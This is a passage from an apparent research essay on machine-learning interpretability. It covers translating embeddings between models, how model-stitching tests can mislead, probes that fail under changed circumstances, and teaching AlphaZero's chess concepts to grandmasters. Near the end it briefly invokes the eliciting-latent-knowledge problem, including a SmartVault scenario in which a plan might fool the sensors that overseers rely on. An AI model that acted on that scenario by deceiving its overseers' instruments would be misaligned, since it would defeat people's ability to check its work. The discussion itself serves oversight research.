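| Wikipedia answers and search questions, like the training data | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Like the training data, translated into CLIP's space | 8,192 | 0–35% |
| Like the training data, translated from CLIP's space | 8,192 | 0–72% |

With 8,192 passages, guessing would be right about 0.01% of the time, so even 1% is far above chance. The result on familiar text is strong evidence that these models share more than neighbour lists. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations for the alignment.

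The translation was much less reliable on unfamiliar text, and on medical records it could make embeddings match less often. GTE and E5, two of the models, are built on the same base network, BERT, and their embeddings already matched 98% of the time without translation. Translating from GTE to E5 lowered this to 54%.

Training was also unstable. For a pair of related models, 14 of 15 random seeds reached 80% accuracy, but for an unrelated pair only 3 of 15 did. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs, but someone with no paired passages would need another way to tell which runs had worked. The method also needs a lot of data. When the number of embeddings from one model was cut from a million to 50,000, one translation was right 81% of the time, but with 10,000 it was right only 1% of the time.

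Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to networks with the same objective and type of input, and a potential and people share neither. Translating between them would also require a large set of points representing human concepts. The nearest substitute might be embeddings of what people have written about materials, but people write about useful and interesting materials, so these embeddings would cover different materials from the potential's. The results for medical records suggest that this mismatch would matter a great deal.

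A successful translation lets people use tools that already exist for the target model. For some pairs of models, Jha and colleagues used a program that reconstructs text from embeddings to recover some information from as many as 80% of 50 emails, as judged by GPT-4o. This supports the third premise of the hopeful argument, since a tool built for one model worked on another. But the tool existed because somebody had first connected the target model's numbers to text.

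### Stitched networks that share no information

Another way to test a map is to check whether a network can use its output. Stitching, which the world-model study also used, does this by joining the first layers of one network (the sender) to the last layers of another (the receiver), usually through a small trained linear layer. If the combined network is as accurate as the receiver was alone, researchers usually conclude that the sender and receiver represent similar information.

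*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) shows that this conclusion can be badly wrong. In one experiment, the receiver had learned to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale, and the sender had learned to name plain patches of colour. The researchers assigned each of the ten colours to a digit, then trained and tested the connection on colour patches alone. The stitched network gave the assigned digit 100% of the time, compared with 99% accuracy for the receiver on real digits.

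Similar tests on larger networks gave similar results:

| Sender | Receiver | Accuracy when stitched just before the last step | Receiver alone, on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network for photographs, ten classes | Network for ten kinds of birdsong | 88% | 78% |
| Random noise in clusters | Network for photographs, 1,000 classes | 100% | 76% |

Smith and colleagues also stitched a digit network to itself with all the labels shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 had to be classified as an 8. This worked too, especially in the later layers. A linear map between two identical networks can therefore send every digit to itself or every digit to the next one. A researcher who knew only that the stitched network was accurate could not tell whether the map translated the digits correctly or got every one wrong.

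Smith and colleagues' explanation is that each sender's representation consisted of well-separated clusters, and the connecting layer learned to map each cluster to an output. When they added noise until the clusters overlapped, accuracy fell.

Stitching interatomic potentials could mislead for a related reason, even though energies don't form clusters. If the receiver's last step is linear, the energy depends on only one direction in its last layer. A sender will then pass the test if a linear map can recover the energy from its layer, whatever else the sender represents about the atoms.

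Failure isn't conclusive either, because training may have missed a map that exists. Smith and colleagues could not stitch a network trained on photographs with altered textures into an ordinary one, at least when they required the combined network to match the ordinary network's accuracy on its own task.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) replies that the standard version of the test is at fault because it doesn't account for the input changes to which each model is insensitive. Training the connection on outputs alone makes the test too lenient, while matching the receiver's activations directly at the connection makes it too strict, because this penalises differences that don't affect the later layers. The paper proposes training the stitched network to reproduce the receiver's activations at every layer from the connection to the one before the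 output.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds a stitched model's error in terms of how well the two representations align, so well-aligned representations should stitch well. Smith and colleagues' experiments show that representations can stitch well without being well aligned. The theoretical paper also suggests stitching from a network with random weights, to measure how much the connecting layer learns by itself.

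### Maps that stop working

The hopeful argument also requires a map to keep working when the model or circumstances change. This may be realistic when only the model's size changes, since the small, medium and large versions of one potential, MACE-MP-0, reconstructed one another's features almost perfectly. But stronger models usually differ in more than size. Among the networks that predicted orbits, those given more past positions made better long-range predictions but encoded the force less precisely. A probe for force that worked on a weaker network could fail on a stronger one because the stronger one represents the orbit as an ellipse.

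A map can fail when circumstances change, even within one model, for the same reason that eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is hard. To predict a furnace thermometer's readings well, for example, a model might represent both the true temperature and the state of the thermometer. In ordinary records the reading equals the temperature, so a probe trained to find the temperature may find the direction for the reading instead. That probe would then give the wrong temperature when the thermometer fails.

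Convergence doesn't help with this ambiguity. If two models represent the furnace in the same way, each contains both directions, and a perfect map between the models sends each direction to its counterpart. A probe that found the wrong direction in one model would also find the wrong direction in the other, and the agreement might make people more confident in the wrong direction. Records from faulty thermometers in furnaces that also had a second instrument would help.

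Where people do have such records, convergence would save work, because they could identify the correct direction in one model and map it to the others using inputs that all the models can process.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A probe can't be fitted to a concept that people lack, because no labels exist for it. Schut and colleagues tried to find such concepts in AlphaZero and then teach them to some of the world's best chess players. The researchers define a concept as a unit of knowledge and assume that the network encodes it as a direction in one of its layers.

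1. **Find a candidate.** When AlphaZero chooses a move, it searches through possible continuations and prefers one of them. The researchers looked for a vector with few non-zero entries whose product with the network's activations is higher along the preferred continuation than along clearly worse ones. Such a vector may capture a reason for the preference.
2. **Check that it is teachable.** They showed examples of the concept to another AI agent that didn't know it, and kept the concept if the agent then played such positions better.
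3. **Check that it is new.** They kept the concept if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in games between people.
4. **Find examples.** They collected positions in which the best continuation uses the concept.

To decide where to look, Schut and colleagues compared 17,184 positions from grandmasters' and AlphaZero's games, counting how many independent directions the activations covered in each layer. The grandmasters' positions covered more directions in the raw input, but AlphaZero's covered more in two late layers, 19 and 23. This is indirect evidence that AlphaZero's play involves something that human play doesn't, because the number of directions is only a rough proxy for the number of concepts.

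In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened king, and most players would capture with a rook on the king's side of the board and keep attacking. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank and regroups on the other side of the board. This plan releases the pressure and is slow, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues say that such a concept is hard to name without oversimplifying it.

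Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve positions that used the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to such positions, and were then tested again. Schut and colleagues report that all four improved. They call the study small and preliminary, and because it compares four people before and after teaching, other factors, such as practice at this kind of puzzle, could explain the improvement. The study is still some of the most direct evidence that people can learn a concept from inside a superhuman network without first having a word for it.

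The study supports a less demanding route than the hopeful argument, because it used one program's concepts and didn't depend on convergence. *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, a forum post, connects the study to Collin Burns's view that methods that find concepts without labels should scale to superhuman systems and offer an approach to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in typical cases.

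Chess may be unusually favourable, though. Schut and colleagues report that the new concepts often combined familiar ones in ways that break the usual principles of good play, so the grandmasters already knew most of the component ideas. The researchers note that other fields may require a new language. The score also measured agreement with AlphaZero's choices. That is reasonable in chess because AlphaZero's results show that its choices are good, but a physicist who learned to reproduce a model's predictions might also learn its errors.

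### Translation without convergence

People could translate a model's concepts without convergence, as long as someone can find a map between those concepts and human ones and check it. Physicists often translate between different descriptions of the same system. For example, a network that learned a Hamiltonian and one that learned a Lagrangian may have similarity scores near chance, even though the Legendre transform converts one theory into the other.

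Convergence would mainly make the map between two representations easier to find. If a concept corresponds to one direction in a representation of 256 numbers, about 256 examples are enough to identify it when the labels are exact. A nonlinear map could need far more, unless someone already knows what kind of formula to look for. Physicists have known the formula connecting Hamiltonian and Lagrangian mechanics since the nineteenth century. The best reason to hope for convergence is that nobody would know what kind of formula to look for when translating a superhuman model's concepts.

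Physics offers an unusually good way to check a map between two descriptions. If the map is right, translating a state and then letting it evolve must give the same result as letting it evolve and then translating it. For example, a unit oscillator at position 1 and momentum 0 has energy 0.5 and phase 0 in the other description. After one unit of time the phase is 1, which translates back to position 0.54 and momentum −0.84. The original law gives the same values. A map with the wrong sign for momentum would pass at the start, where the momentum is 0, but would predict +0.84 after one unit of time.

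This test can't catch every mistake. The quarter turn that puts momentum in place of position passes at every moment because it preserves the law of motion. Measuring the position at a known time would reveal the error, so a map has to match both the law and the measurements.

Experiments allow stricter tests. If a direction in a potential's activations is thought to encode the spacing between atoms, a researcher can compress a real crystal and see whether the activations move along that direction. Changing the activations by the same amount should then change the model's predictions in the same way that compression changes the crystal. A proposed meaning must also have consistent units, and a quantity interpreted as energy must stay constant in an isolated system.

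The hardest test of a new concept resembles the one the grandmasters took. A physicist who has learned the concept should be able to predict, without the model's help, the results of experiments the model did not help choose. Because those results come from nature, they can also show that the model was wrong.

A laboratory has an advantage over the SmartVault's owners, whose only evidence comes from sensors that a plan might have fooled, because it can measure one quantity with several instruments that fail for different reasons. Part of this advantage disappears when a program uses the model to search millions of hypothetical crystals for the most stable one, since it will tend to pick crystals whose stability the model overestimates. A translation that passed every test on ordinary crystals would therefore need to be checked against new measurements of the ones the search selected.
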